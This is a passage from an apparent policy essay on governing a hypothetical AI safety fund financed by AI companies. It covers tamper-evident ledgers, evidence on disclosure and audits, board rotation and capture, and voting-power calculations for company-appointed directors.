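In a toy version, each new fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 31, starting from zero, adding the new grant's amount in millions of dollars, and keeping the last three digits. If someone later changes the first grant from $100 million to $60 million, recalculating the chain changes the first fingerprint from 100 to 60 and also changes every later fingerprint, even if the other grants stay the same.

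| Entry | Original grant | Original fingerprint | Grant after the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 100 | $60 million | 060 |
| 2 | $15 million | 115 | $15 million | 875 |
| 3 | $25 million | 590 | $25 million | 150 |

The editor changed only the first entry, but the last fingerprint went from 590 to 150. Anyone who wrote down 590 can tell that something earlier in the ledger is different. With this toy calculation, the editor could easily adjust a second entry until the result came back to 590, but SHA-256 makes that infeasible.

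Outsiders have to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, because otherwise the fund could edit the ledger and recalculate every fingerprint without being detected. In 1995 the company Surety began printing such a fingerprint each week in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, where nobody could alter it afterwards. The invented fund could send its latest fingerprint to its auditor, a few newspapers and a university library each day. It would correct honest mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one.

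But a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the fund made it. If the laboratory reports paying Company A $4 million instead of $40 million, the chain will preserve the false figure. It also can't reveal a payment that nobody entered. The auditor, who has access to the invoices, must check for both problems.

### The WHO Foundation's missing names

The WHO Foundation raises money for the World Health Organization (WHO) from companies and wealthy donors, including some that the WHO can't accept money from directly. The Swiss-based foundation publishes tables of its donations, although The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it has no legal duty to name its donors.

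Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025), in *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, added up the gifts listed in the foundation's tables from its launch in 2020 to the end of 2023. Of the $82.8 million disclosed, $51.6 million, or 62%, came from anonymous donors. The anonymous share rose from 34% in the first reporting period, which ended in December 2021, to 73% in 2022 and 87% in 2023. The foundation also published the tables as PDFs, dated each gift only by reporting period, and gave only a programme title to describe each gift's purpose.

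The WHO Foundation disputes the impression this gives in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), which puts anonymous gifts at about 5% of contributions from 2021 to 2024. The foundation says that its staff know who every donor is and vet them all, and that donors have no influence on WHO policy. The largest formerly anonymous donor was the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation, a Swiss philanthropy that owns the watchmaker Rolex.

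The extra year can't explain most of the difference between 62% and 5%. The foundation puts its total for 2021 to 2024 at more than $100 million, and $51.6 million is about half of $100 million. The main reason is probably that large donors have since agreed to be named. If so, each figure could be roughly right for the date it was calculated. A ledger that kept its old entries and dated each change would have made that clear.

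The secrecy may have hidden nothing troubling, since a watchmaker's owner has no evident conflict of interest with public health. But until the donor was named, outsiders couldn't tell it from a soft drinks company. The foundation's point that the money paid for its own operations, not for WHO programmes, is only partly reassuring, because a donor who covers a fundraising body's running costs may have more influence over it than one who pays for a single vaccination campaign.

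Critics could respond when the foundation did name donors. *The WHO Foundation Needs Stronger Safeguards Against Health-Harming Industries* (2026), a letter from researchers at Massey University in New Zealand, objects to a gift from an alcohol and tobacco retailer and cites the foundation's table for 2022.

The WHO Foundation's *Gift Acceptance Frequently Asked Questions* states a policy of naming donors of more than $100,000, with exceptions, but the foundation also asks donors for permission. A policy that depends on permission fails precisely when the donor has something to hide. An AI fund could make consent to publication a condition of accepting any large gift.

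The same page also explains why the foundation's published totals differ. One set counts pledges, another counts money received, and the audited accounts leave out some overheads and use Swiss francs. These differences are not improper, but tracing a gift requires a single record that shows the pledge, the receipt and the onward payment separately.

### Schools in Uganda and audits in Brazil

The best-known evidence that publishing payments can reduce misuse comes from Uganda. In the 1990s the central government gave district officials a grant for each primary school pupil to pass on to schools. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) reports that the average school received 24% of its entitlement in 1995, and more than half of schools received nothing. The government then began printing the monthly transfers to each district in newspapers. By 2001 the average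 school received 82%.

Reinikka and Svensson used each school's distance from the nearest newspaper outlet to test whether the newspapers caused the change, since comparing 1995 with 2001 can't show this. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant's rules and when the money was due, and better-informed schools gained more. A one standard deviation increase in a head teacher's knowledge, roughly the difference between an average score and a fairly high one, was associated with a gain of 44 percentage points in the share of money that arrived. Kuecken and Valfort (2015), in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, reanalysed the data and confirmed that the campaign reduced diversion, but could not support the original finding that pupils learned more as a result.

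Hubbard (2007) argues in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* that popular accounts give the newspapers too much credit. Over the same years, Uganda abolished compulsory school fees and stopped bundling the school grant with other money in a single transfer to each district. Foreign donors also made their support conditional on better monitoring. The grant grew so much that the real value of the diverted money fell by only 12%.

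That last figure is less damaging than it sounds, because Hubbard's notes put the 2001 grant at 38.9 billion shillings, of which about 7 billion was diverted. At the 1995 rate, about 30 billion would have been. Something clearly reduced the diversion, but it is uncertain how much of the reduction was due to the newspapers. Hubbard reports that schools improved by 58 percentage points on average, and that schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than schools without. The true effect could be larger if news also reached schools that had no newspaper. Reinikka and Svensson once attributed nearly three quarters of the improvement to the campaign, but Svensson later told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind that estimate.

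Brazil offers a cleaner test because it chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery. Starting in 2003, a federal agency sent 10 to 15 auditors to each selected municipality for a week or two, then published their reports online and shared them with the police and prosecutors. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, which were also 20% more likely to face legal action afterwards.

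They estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the reduction, with voters playing a much smaller part. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* adds that this legal effect occurred mainly in municipalities with a judicial district. Publicity also helped. An audited town's neighbours reduced their own corruption by 7.5% if they had a local AM radio station, while neighbours without local media showed no such effect. The audits did not reduce ordinary mismanagement, such as misfiled documents.

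An 8% reduction is modest. Auditors found that officials had diverted about 30% of the money audited, so the same proportional cut would leave nearly 28% diverted. The Brazilian programme also combined publication with inspection and a real prospect of prosecution, so a fund that only publishes its ledger would probably see a smaller reduction.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The hypothetical fund's directors will often rely on experts with ties to the contributing companies. The usual answer is to make the experts disclose those ties, but there is some evidence that disclosure can backfire.

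In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from students who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and in half of that group's sessions a note told the guesser so. The jars held $18.16 on average. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, the average suggestion was $16.48 from advisers paid for accuracy, $20.16 from those with an undisclosed conflict, and $24.16 from those with a disclosed conflict. Compared with their own private estimates, advisers with a conflict exaggerated by $3.32 when it was secret and by more than $7 when it was disclosed.

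There are two likely reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and may feel less guilty because the listener was warned. Listeners didn't discount the advice enough.

Those advisers couldn't avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first reproduced the harmful effect with a different guessing task, then let advisers choose between a conflicted payment scheme and a clean one. When advisers had to disclose their choice, 33% took the conflicted scheme, compared with 63% when they didn't. With disclosure, 35% of the people they advised guessed correctly, compared with 14% without it.

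This distinction matters a lot for an AI fund. Reviewers can sell their shares in contributing companies before joining the panel, and a rule that publishes their holdings may lead some to do so. The fund can't easily avoid depending on the companies whose shares it holds, and disclosing that dependence might do little except ease the directors' consciences.

Even the encouraging results may not fully hold outside the lab. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A scientist who has spent five years working with a company may sincerely believe its models are safe, and listeners will find that bias much harder to correct for.

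### What happened to payments to doctors

Open Payments, a US database of drug and device companies' payments to doctors, is probably the closest large example of the ledger described here. A 2010 law requires the companies to report these payments, and the public has been able to search the data since September 2014. Companies spend an estimated $180 million a year to comply.

Disclosure laws have had mixed effects on payments. A 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues compared states where disclosure was new with Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws. Four large drug companies bought meals for fewer doctors in the newly covered states, but travel payments showed no significant change in the main analysis. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that surgeons received more payments after the law, mostly food and drink, but the median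 payment was smaller. Smaller payments could look like progress in a ledger that lists only separate payments, so it should also give each recipient's yearly total.

Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, conclude that disclosure laws work when they require detailed, accessible records and carry penalties. Their main evidence is that Massachusetts's strict law cut travel payments by 44%, while weaker laws in three other states had negligible effects. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 44% comes from a four-year comparison with Maryland, where travel payments fell by that much relative to Massachusetts once the federal law arrived. This suggests that the Massachusetts law had already had the same effect. The equivalent figure for Minnesota, one of the states they class as weaker, was about 51%, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical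 significance. Massachusetts had also banned gifts, so the whole effect can't be attributed to disclosure.

Changes in prescribing are even smaller. In 2021 the law expanded to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nadeem and colleagues found that the share of generic drugs in their prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors', too little to matter much clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of what they prescribed, so there was limited room for improvement.

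One reason for the weak effect may be that few patients look at the data. *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry* cites a national survey in which 12.9% of patients in 2016 knew that the payment data was public, up from 9.8% before its release. Only 3.1% knew whether their own doctor had taken industry money. Even so, *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, which followed 1,388 adults, linked publication to lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not those people knew of any payment. An honest AI safety researcher could similarly lose the public's trust by appearing in a database alongside people with serious conflicts of interest.

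### What publication costs

Some grantees have good reasons to want privacy. If the hypothetical fund supports people who have lost work, publishing their names would expose their finances to neighbours and employers. Totals by region and occupation would be enough, provided the groups are too large for anyone to identify an individual. A researcher who criticises a contributing company may also fear losing access to its models. That problem is harder to solve, because the public has a legitimate interest in knowing who receives research money.

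Attackers might learn where to look from the purpose line of a safety research grant, such as one to test whether an AI agent could help someone make a pathogen. The fund could publish the recipient and the amount at once and hold back the technical details for a fixed time. Similarly, software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

The hash chain can make such delays more trustworthy. The fund writes the full entry on the day of the grant, adds random characters so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes only the fingerprint. When it releases the text a year later, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. The fund should set the release date at the start and get the auditor's approval before extending it. Otherwise a company could call an embarrassing test of its own model security-sensitive and keep it hidden indefinitely.

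A few entries are too dangerous to release at all, and the only option may be to let auditors alone read them. The public then has to trust the auditors, so the fund should keep this category small and publish its size. Outsiders could then question the fund if, for example, $600 million of a $2 billion grants budget were in entries that only auditors could read.

Publication could also make the directors timid, because people can see a failed grant and the name attached to it but don't notice a promising project that the board was too nervous to support. Publishing votes but delaying the record of the discussion would help somewhat. The US Federal Reserve announces its interest rate decisions immediately but releases full transcripts about five years later. The study of payments to surgeons is mildly reassuring. It found no change in companies' research payments after disclosure began, although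 a company paying for research on its own products has stronger reasons to continue than a fund choosing among strangers.

### When publication changes behaviour

The Ugandan head teachers knew exactly how much they were owed and had every reason to complain if it didn't arrive. No laboratory is owed a grant from the invented fund, so the fund's ledger has no readers in the same position. The closest are rejected applicants and rival suppliers. The fund could help them check its decisions by publishing its selection criteria in advance and sending each applicant their scores.

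Readers also need some way to act on what they learn. EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda*, a summary of research on publishing politicians' performance, reports larger effects in constituencies with more political competition. Similarly, a director who is certain of reappointment has little to fear from a public record. The summary also found that information released too close to an election left no time for politicians to improve or for challengers to come forward.

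The fund could pay $50 million of the $100 million grant at the start and make the rest conditional on a published list of the laboratory's planned suppliers, with 30 days for comments. In that time, a competitor of Company A could offer a lower price where its models would work equally well, and the directors could still refuse the second payment. If the list appeared only after the laboratory had spent the whole grant, it would be too late to change where the $40 million went.

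## Rotating board seats

Rotation removes directors on a timetable, whereas a public ledger can embarrass them but can't remove them. The term "rotation" covers three rules with quite different effects on a contributing company's influence.

### Company seats, term limits and outside seats

A fund can rotate its company seats among the companies that contribute. Suppose six more companies joined the invented fund, and all nine took turns in the three company seats for three years at a time. No company could then represent the industry permanently, and a company might well be off the board when a grant to test its model came up. But the companies as a group would keep their three votes, so rotation would do little to protect a proposal they all disliked, such as research that would support a new tax on AI.

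A term limit applies to every director, including independent ones, and mainly guards against personal ties. A director who has attended meetings with a company's executives for ten years may stop asking awkward questions without deciding to.

A fund can also rotate seats among outside constituencies, such as unions, universities and civil society groups. This brings in people with other interests and prevents any single group from permanently representing the public. But a constituency may have hundreds of members and only one seat.

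Countries have long shared seats on the World Bank's board. According to the Bank, its five largest shareholders each appoint an executive director, and the other directors stand for election every two years. Countries that share a seat agree among themselves which of them will nominate the director, without the Bank's involvement. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) reports that one African director represents 23 countries and another 22. If 23 countries took equal two-year turns, each would hold the seat for two years in every 46. If fifty universities took four-year turns in one seat on the invented fund's board, a full rotation would take 200 years. In practice the universities would have to elect someone, and the richest or best-organised would probably have the most say.

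### How quickly a board can change hands

Staggered terms end in different years, so only part of the board changes at once. The invented fund's eight independent directors could serve four years each, with two leaving every year. To start the cycle, the first eight would draw lots so that two served one year, two served two years, two served three and two served four.

A majority on the 11-member board is six votes, so the three company-appointed directors need three allies if they vote together. Suppose the companies capture the appointment process, so that every new independent director is in practice an ally. They could do this without breaking any rule. For example, a nominating committee might ask the companies which candidates understand the technology, and the companies might name people they like who meet the formal definition of independence.

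With four-year terms, two allies join the board each year, so the companies have five votes after the first year and seven, a majority, after the second. With two-year terms, four independent directors leave each year, so the companies have seven votes after one round of appointments. In general, if each term lasts *T* years, the fund replaces an average of 8/*T* independent directors a year, and the companies need about 3*T*/8 years, rounded up to a whole year, to gain three allies.

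This makes long terms look safer, but they give personal ties more time to form. The last column of the table counts the independent directors who have served more than five years, assuming nobody serves a second term.

| Length of term | Independent directors replaced each year | Years for a captured process to deliver a majority | Independent directors past their fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 1 | 0 |
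| 4 years | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 years | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 8 years | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If directors tended to grow sympathetic to the companies after five years, eight-year terms would always leave three sympathetic directors on the board. The companies would then have their majority without controlling any appointments. Five years is arbitrary, and some directors would never grow sympathetic. Even so, there is a trade-off, because rotation limits entrenchment but faster rotation gives whoever controls the appointments more seats to fill.

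Short terms also make one bad round of appointments more harmful. Under two-year terms, four allies appointed in one year would give the companies a majority until those directors left, even if the next round was honest. Under four-year terms, one bad round would leave the companies one vote short of a majority. Short terms do allow a captured board to be repaired faster. If all eight independent directors were allies, honest appointments would break the companies' majority in two years under two-year terms and in three years under four-year terms.

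### Why the appointer matters more

Term length affects how quickly companies can capture a board, but whether they can depends on who appoints its members. If the companies can place allies in three of every eight independent seats, they'll eventually have a majority however long the terms are. If Anthropic picks the replacements for the four managers of its own fund, a term limit will mostly give the company regular chances to choose someone more agreeable.

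Dividing the power to appoint directors is a better protection. Four outside bodies, perhaps a scientific academy, a union federation, a consumer group and a court, could each fill two of the invented fund's independent seats. A company that captured one body would gain at most two allies and still be one vote short. It would have to capture a second, which would be harder to do quietly. A board whose directors choose their own successors lacks this protection.

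### What a temporary seat is worth

Outside groups can have their own reasons to want a seat. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker, 2010) found that developing countries could expect, while serving on the World Bank's board, more than double the funding that other developing countries got from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the bank's main lending arm for middle-income countries. The difference averaged $60 million and grew in years when many countries wanted loans, particularly for countries in the most influential seats.

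Kaja and Werker think informal rules and norms in the boardroom explain this better than voting power does. Directors who meet every week may find it hard to turn down a colleague's country. If so, neither limiting votes nor asking the director to leave the room for one decision would prevent the problem. In the invented fund, a university with a seat might have unusual success with its grant applications, and rotation would pass that advantage from one university to the next.

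They found no significant effect at the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries. This is likely because it allocates much of its money by formula, which leaves less for directors to influence. The invented fund could similarly use fixed scoring rules, or it could make a director's institution ineligible for grants during the term. The ban would be cleaner, but it would give the universities best able to judge AI research a strong reason to refuse the seat.

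Outsiders may also pay the people who hold temporary seats. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members and ten others that serve two-year terms. Five of the ten are replaced each year, and none can be re-elected immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid developing countries received during their terms with what they received at other times. US aid rose by 59% on average while a country was on the council, and UN development aid by 8%. US aid averaged about $26 million a year in 1996 dollars across the whole sample, so a 59% increase would be worth roughly $16 million.

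Aid to a country was no higher than usual in the year before its election to the council, rose in the election year, and essentially returned to its old level within two years of the country's departure. This timing counts against two other explanations for the increase: that a seat draws attention to a country's needs, or that the country's standing in the world was already rising. The increase also depended on how much the votes mattered. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the council. US aid to members rose by nearly 170% in the third of years with the most coverage and hardly changed in the third with the least.

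The 59% average narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 8% average falls well short of it, but the results for the busiest years are statistically significant. It is also hard to explain why aid would follow the news and the election calendar so closely unless the US was paying temporary members for influence, even though they have no veto.

Rotation kept the payments from becoming permanent and made buyers start again with each new member, but it didn't make the seats less worth buying. A contributing company could likewise fund a director's university laboratory for two years and then stop.

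Money can also affect who wins the seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to be elected to the council. If universities elected one of the invented fund's directors, a company could improve a candidate's chances by financing a programme that the candidate's laboratory shared with universities whose votes the candidate needed.

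### Waiting before and after service

A *cooling-off period* is a required gap between two roles that might conflict. A gap before board service keeps someone from leaving a contributing company and immediately becoming an independent director. A gap after service keeps a director from going straight to a job at one of those companies, so directors have less reason to vote with such a job in mind.

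The European Union applies a similar rule to auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. An audit firm must normally leave a client after ten years and wait four before returning (Federsel, 2024, *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*). The partners who lead the audit must leave after seven years and wait three. Without the wait, an auditor could step aside for a year and return to the same client.

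The Security Council evidence suggests that restrictions for the invented fund should start when someone becomes a candidate, because aid rose in the year of election, before the new members had cast a vote. The aid also went to countries, not to their diplomats, which suggests that a rule covering only a director's own salary and shares would miss a large gift to the director's employer. The fund should at least require candidates' institutions to report such gifts from nomination until two years after the term ends.

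Strict waiting periods make directors harder to find. The fund needs 20 new independent directors every decade with four-year terms, and 40 with two-year terms. Many people who understand the most advanced AI systems have recently worked for the few companies that build them, or taken research money from those companies. The fund could require a three-year gap after employment but accept a small research grant that the candidate has disclosed. It may also have to pay directors during the waiting period after they leave the board, because otherwise only people with secure jobs or private wealth could afford to serve.

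### The Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust Company manages an endowment for the Milton Hershey School, which educates children from low-income families in Pennsylvania. The endowment, worth about $12 billion in 2016, includes a controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company, which makes the trust's position similar to the invented fund's in one important way.

The trust already had a customary ten-year limit on board service. Fortune (2016) reported that three trustees had exceeded it and that the state attorney general's office, which oversees charities, was asking them to leave. The office was also investigating excessive spending. The trustees had spent more than $3.6 million on lawyers to investigate possible insider trading and a conflict of interest among themselves, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. Those investigations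 cleared the trustees concerned.

FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016) describes the settlement, which limited directors to ten years on the board, with one extra year allowed for continuity or other exceptional circumstances. Three named directors had to leave by the end of 2016 and two more by the end of 2017. The board also had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before electing anyone, with details of the candidate's experience and any relationship to existing directors.

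The limit seems to have held so far. The Hershey Trust Company's *Board of Directors* page lists 15 elected directors in 2026, none of whom joined before 2016. An outside official with legal powers was able to limit directors' tenure after the trust's own custom had failed to do so.

It is much less clear whether the limit improved the trust's conduct. The settlement also capped directors' pay and tightened the conflict rules, so nobody can credit the term limit alone with any later improvement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016) also reported critics' complaints that questionable spending had continued after earlier agreements with the attorney general in 2003 and 2013.

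The trust's existing directors also still choose the new ones, although the attorney general's 30 days' notice gives an outsider time to object. Milton Hershey School announced that the trust and school boards, which have the same members, had elected three new directors for terms starting in January 2026.

Forcing out long-serving directors also left many seats to fill at once, which a captured appointment process could exploit. The trust planned to expand its board from ten members to 13, and with five enforced departures and one other resignation, Fortune (2016) counted nine openings. Whoever made those appointments would choose more than two thirds of the new board. Replacing many directors at once can also lead to another wave of departures years later. Five of the 15 elected directors now on the board joined in 2016 or 2017, so they will reach the ten-year limit within about two years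 of each other. If the invented fund ever had to replace many directors at once, it should give the newcomers terms of different lengths.

### What auditor rotation costs

Company auditing also provides evidence on what happens when someone with years of knowledge has to leave. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so a long, comfortable relationship between them is an obvious danger. Italy has required companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975.

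Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* that new Italian auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16% less. Their later fees more than recovered the discount. Departing auditors worked as hard as before but charged 7% more in their final year. Audited earnings figures were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later, as one would expect if a new auditor needs time to learn the business.

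A different Italian study points to another cause. Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* describes work by Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta on audit firms that could serve three consecutive three-year terms. The researchers used cautious accounting by the client as a sign of audit quality, and found that accounting was most cautious in the last term, when the client could no longer reappoint the firm. This may be partly because auditors learn the client's business over time. But they have already had three years to learn it by the start of the second term, and quality was still lower in that term than in the third, so the wish for reappointment probably matters too.

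The wider research is divided. Of the 128 studies Florio (2024) classified in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, 43 had positive findings, 41 negative, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. Of the 80 studies that looked only at changing the audit firm, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Many of those relied on how long auditors had stayed by choice, which is weak evidence about a compulsory change, whereas the Italian studies examined mandatory rotation in practice.

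Researchers also disagree about whether to replace the whole audit firm or only the partner in charge. Federsel examined 6,103 yearly audit reports from companies in 29 European countries and compared the main problem areas that auditors listed each year. The list changed considerably when a new firm arrived, but only slightly when a new partner took over within the same firm. Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Auditor rotation*, conclude from the recent literature that changing firms has limited or negative effects on audit quality, and that changing partners may be the better balance. Both findings can be true, because a new firm can look at different things without judging them any better.

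The evidence on reappointing auditors seems relevant to the invented fund's directors, though they don't produce anything as measurable as a set of accounts. Hershey's directors serve one-year terms and need their colleagues' votes to stay, up to nine times, which gives them a reason every year not to annoy the majority. A single nonrenewable term of about six years would remove that reason and still give directors time to learn. Based on the figures in the table, anyone who captured the appointment process would also need two or three years to appoint a majority.

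### Inexperienced directors

Rotation can weaken a board even when nobody gains control of the appointments. A new director of the invented fund might have to judge, within weeks, whether a $100 million proposal for detecting deception in AI agents would work. The people best able to explain the proposal may work for the company whose agents it would test. Even if they are honest, the director could come away with the company's view of which risks are serious. Under two-year terms, half the independent directors would always be in their first year, while the companies could send people who had worked on the technology for a decade.

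The World Bank's shared seats have a similar problem. The Bretton Woods Project points out that directors' offices have fixed limits on staff, however many countries they represent. The African directors must therefore review dozens of complex documents on the same deadlines as directors who answer to a single government. Directors with too few staff may struggle to use their votes well.

The main remedy is an independent *secretariat*, a permanent staff that the fund itself hires and pays. It would keep records of past decisions and give directors technical advice that doesn't come from the companies. If the invented fund spent $10 million a year on this, or 0.5% of its grants budget, it could employ 40 specialists at an average cost of $250,000 each. Recruitment would be difficult because AI companies pay their best researchers far more. Some staff would hope to join those companies later,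 so they too would need cooling-off rules.

A permanent staff can also become entrenched, especially when each new director depends on it. Federsel suggests that new audit partners may change so little because their firms use standard methods and gradual handovers. New directors who rely on the same advisers could similarly approve the same sorts of grant as their predecessors. Every few years, the fund could bring in reviewers who have never worked for it or for a contributing company to re-score a sample of accepted and rejected proposals without seeing the original scores.

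Overlapping terms reduce the dependence on staff. With four-year staggered terms, six of the eight independent directors would always have at least a year's experience. For six months before they start, incoming directors could attend meetings without a vote and read the files on earlier disputes with the companies. Departing directors could stay available for another six months, also without a vote, to answer newcomers' questions, such as why the board had rejected a proposal.

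## Minority votes for the contributing companies

A fund that wants the contributing companies' expertise can let them join board meetings without voting, or give them too few votes to win alone.

### From no seat to a few votes

A fund can keep the companies off its board and send them written questions when it needs advice. The directors can then argue freely about a company's model, and the company learns little about which grants are coming. But the directors only get answers to the questions they think to ask. If Company A was about to withdraw the model that a $20 million grant would test, the directors might not find out until they had approved the grant.

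An *observer* attends meetings, reads the meeting papers and can usually speak, but has no vote. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, held such a seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. An observer from Company A could warn the invented fund about the withdrawn model. But the company would also learn from the meeting papers, perhaps a year before publication, that a university was looking for faults in its products. Observers ordinarily owe the organisation no fiduciary duty, so in that respect they are freer than voting directors to serve their employer. The fund could require observers to sign a confidentiality agreement and invite them only for items on which it wants advice.

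Observer status can also be a step towards a vote. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programmes in poorer countries, has a non-voting seat for governments that have each pledged at least $10 million but have no share in a voting seat. The Global Fund's *Board Decisions* records that the board asked for a process to give new donor governments a share in a voting seat once they had given enough over two consecutive funding periods. That may be a good way to attract governments, but in an AI fund it would let a company gain a vote by giving enough money.

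The third option is a capped minority of votes, such as the three company seats on the invented fund's 11-member board. Some donors have obtained more, such as BP, which appointed half of the board that distributed its research money after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Directors with votes owe a duty to the fund, and a public ledger can show how they voted. The companies gain more power than the number of seats suggests, because directors who always vote together have more influence than the same number voting independently.

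### Measuring the power of three votes

The *Banzhaf index* measures a voter's power by counting how often that voter could change the result by switching sides. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who argued in 1965 that the votes of three of the six members of a county board in New York could never affect the outcome.

On the invented fund's board, a proposal needs six votes out of 11. If the three company-appointed directors vote as a bloc, they decide the result whenever three, four or five of the eight independent directors vote yes. With fewer than three independent yes votes the proposal fails, and with more than five it passes, however the companies vote. The independent directors can vote yes or no in 256 combinations. Three of them vote yes in 56 of these, four in 70 and five in 56, so the bloc decides the result in 182 combinations, or 71%.

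An independent director is decisive only when exactly five of the other ten votes are in favour. If the companies vote yes, exactly two of the other seven independent directors must also vote yes, which can happen in 21 ways. If the companies vote no, exactly five of the seven must vote yes, which can also happen in 21 ways. Each independent director is therefore decisive in 42 of 256 combinations, or 16%.

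To compare the voters, the index divides each count by the total of all the counts:

182 + (8 × 42) = 518

The companies have 27% of the votes but 182/518, or about 35%, of the power. Each independent director has 9% of the votes and about 8% of the power. If the three company directors voted separately, their combined share of the power would also be 27%. So all the extra power comes from voting together, which a cap on seats doesn't prevent.

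The index assumes that every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no and that nobody's vote depends on anyone else's, which is rarely true of real boards. If each independent director had an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, the companies' bloc would be decisive only about 20% of the time. If four independent directors always voted one way and the other four always voted the other, the bloc would decide every vote. The index is most useful for comparing voting rules before anyone knows who will sit on the board.

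### Why a higher threshold can help the companies

Requiring more votes to pass a decision makes it harder for the companies to push something through, but it also makes it easier for them to block what the independent directors want.

| Votes needed out of 11 | Independent allies the companies need to pass a proposal | Independent allies they need to block one | Passing votes that the companies could have blocked |
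|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 71% |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 90% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

If a decision needs eight of 11 votes, the companies and one ally can form a *blocking minority*, a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one. If it needs nine, the companies can block it by themselves, even if all eight independent directors support it.

The last column uses a measure proposed by the sociologist James Coleman. It counts how many of the vote combinations that pass a proposal would have failed if the companies had changed sides. The Banzhaf index is misleading here because the companies' share falls from 35% at a threshold of six to 24% at eight and 18% at nine, even though they can nearly always stop a proposal that has enough support to pass. Their share falls because most proposals fail by a wide margin when voting is random and the threshold is high,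 so the companies are rarely decisive.

A contributing company may only want to block spending. If it worries that a test will produce an alarming result, it just needs to keep the fund from paying for that test.

### How a minority gains more than its votes

Absences can increase the companies' influence. A *quorum* is the minimum number of directors who must be present for a meeting to make decisions. Suppose the invented fund's quorum is six and a majority of those present can approve a grant. If only three independent directors attend with the three company directors, four votes are enough, so the companies need one ally instead of three. If approval instead requires a share of the full board, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. At a threshold of eight of 11, the absence of one independent director would give the companies a veto.

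The quorum should be at least five of the eight independent directors, and company directors should not count toward it. If the quorum were any nine directors, the companies could prevent a meeting by staying away.

Committees can concentrate a minority's votes. If two company directors sit on a five-member grants committee, they need only one ally for a majority. By the Banzhaf calculation, they would have 50% of the committee's power with 40% of its votes. If the full board usually accepts the committee's recommendations, the companies' influence over grants will be closer to 50% than to the 35% they have on the board.

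Whoever sets the agenda can sometimes choose the winner without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the invented fund can afford only one of three projects: tests of AI models, a study of job losses or new safety tools. The directors rank them as follows.

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 company directors | Tools | Tests | Job study |
| 3 independent directors | Tests | Job study | Tools |
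| 3 independent directors | Job study | Tools | Tests |
| 2 independent directors | Tools | Tests | Job study |

The board votes between two projects, then between the winner and the third, so the order determines which project wins. If it starts with the tests and the job study, the tests win by 8 to 3 and then lose to the tools by 8 to 3. The companies get their first choice, although six of the eight independent directors prefer the job study to the tools. If the board starts with the job study and the tools, the job study wins by 6 to 5 and then loses to the tests. If it starts with the tests and the tools, the job study wins. An independent chair should fix the order before seeing how directors rank the projects, or all the directors could rank the three projects at once.

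The fund's staff may matter more than any of these rules, because they decide which proposals reach the board and how to describe them. A chief executive who owes the job to the companies could steer the fund for them even if they had no votes. Companies can also get confidential information through current or former staff. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included misusing secret lists of the audits that the US audit regulator planned to inspect. Former employees of the regulator who had joined KPMG helped it obtain the lists.

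### Who elects the Federal Reserve Banks' directors

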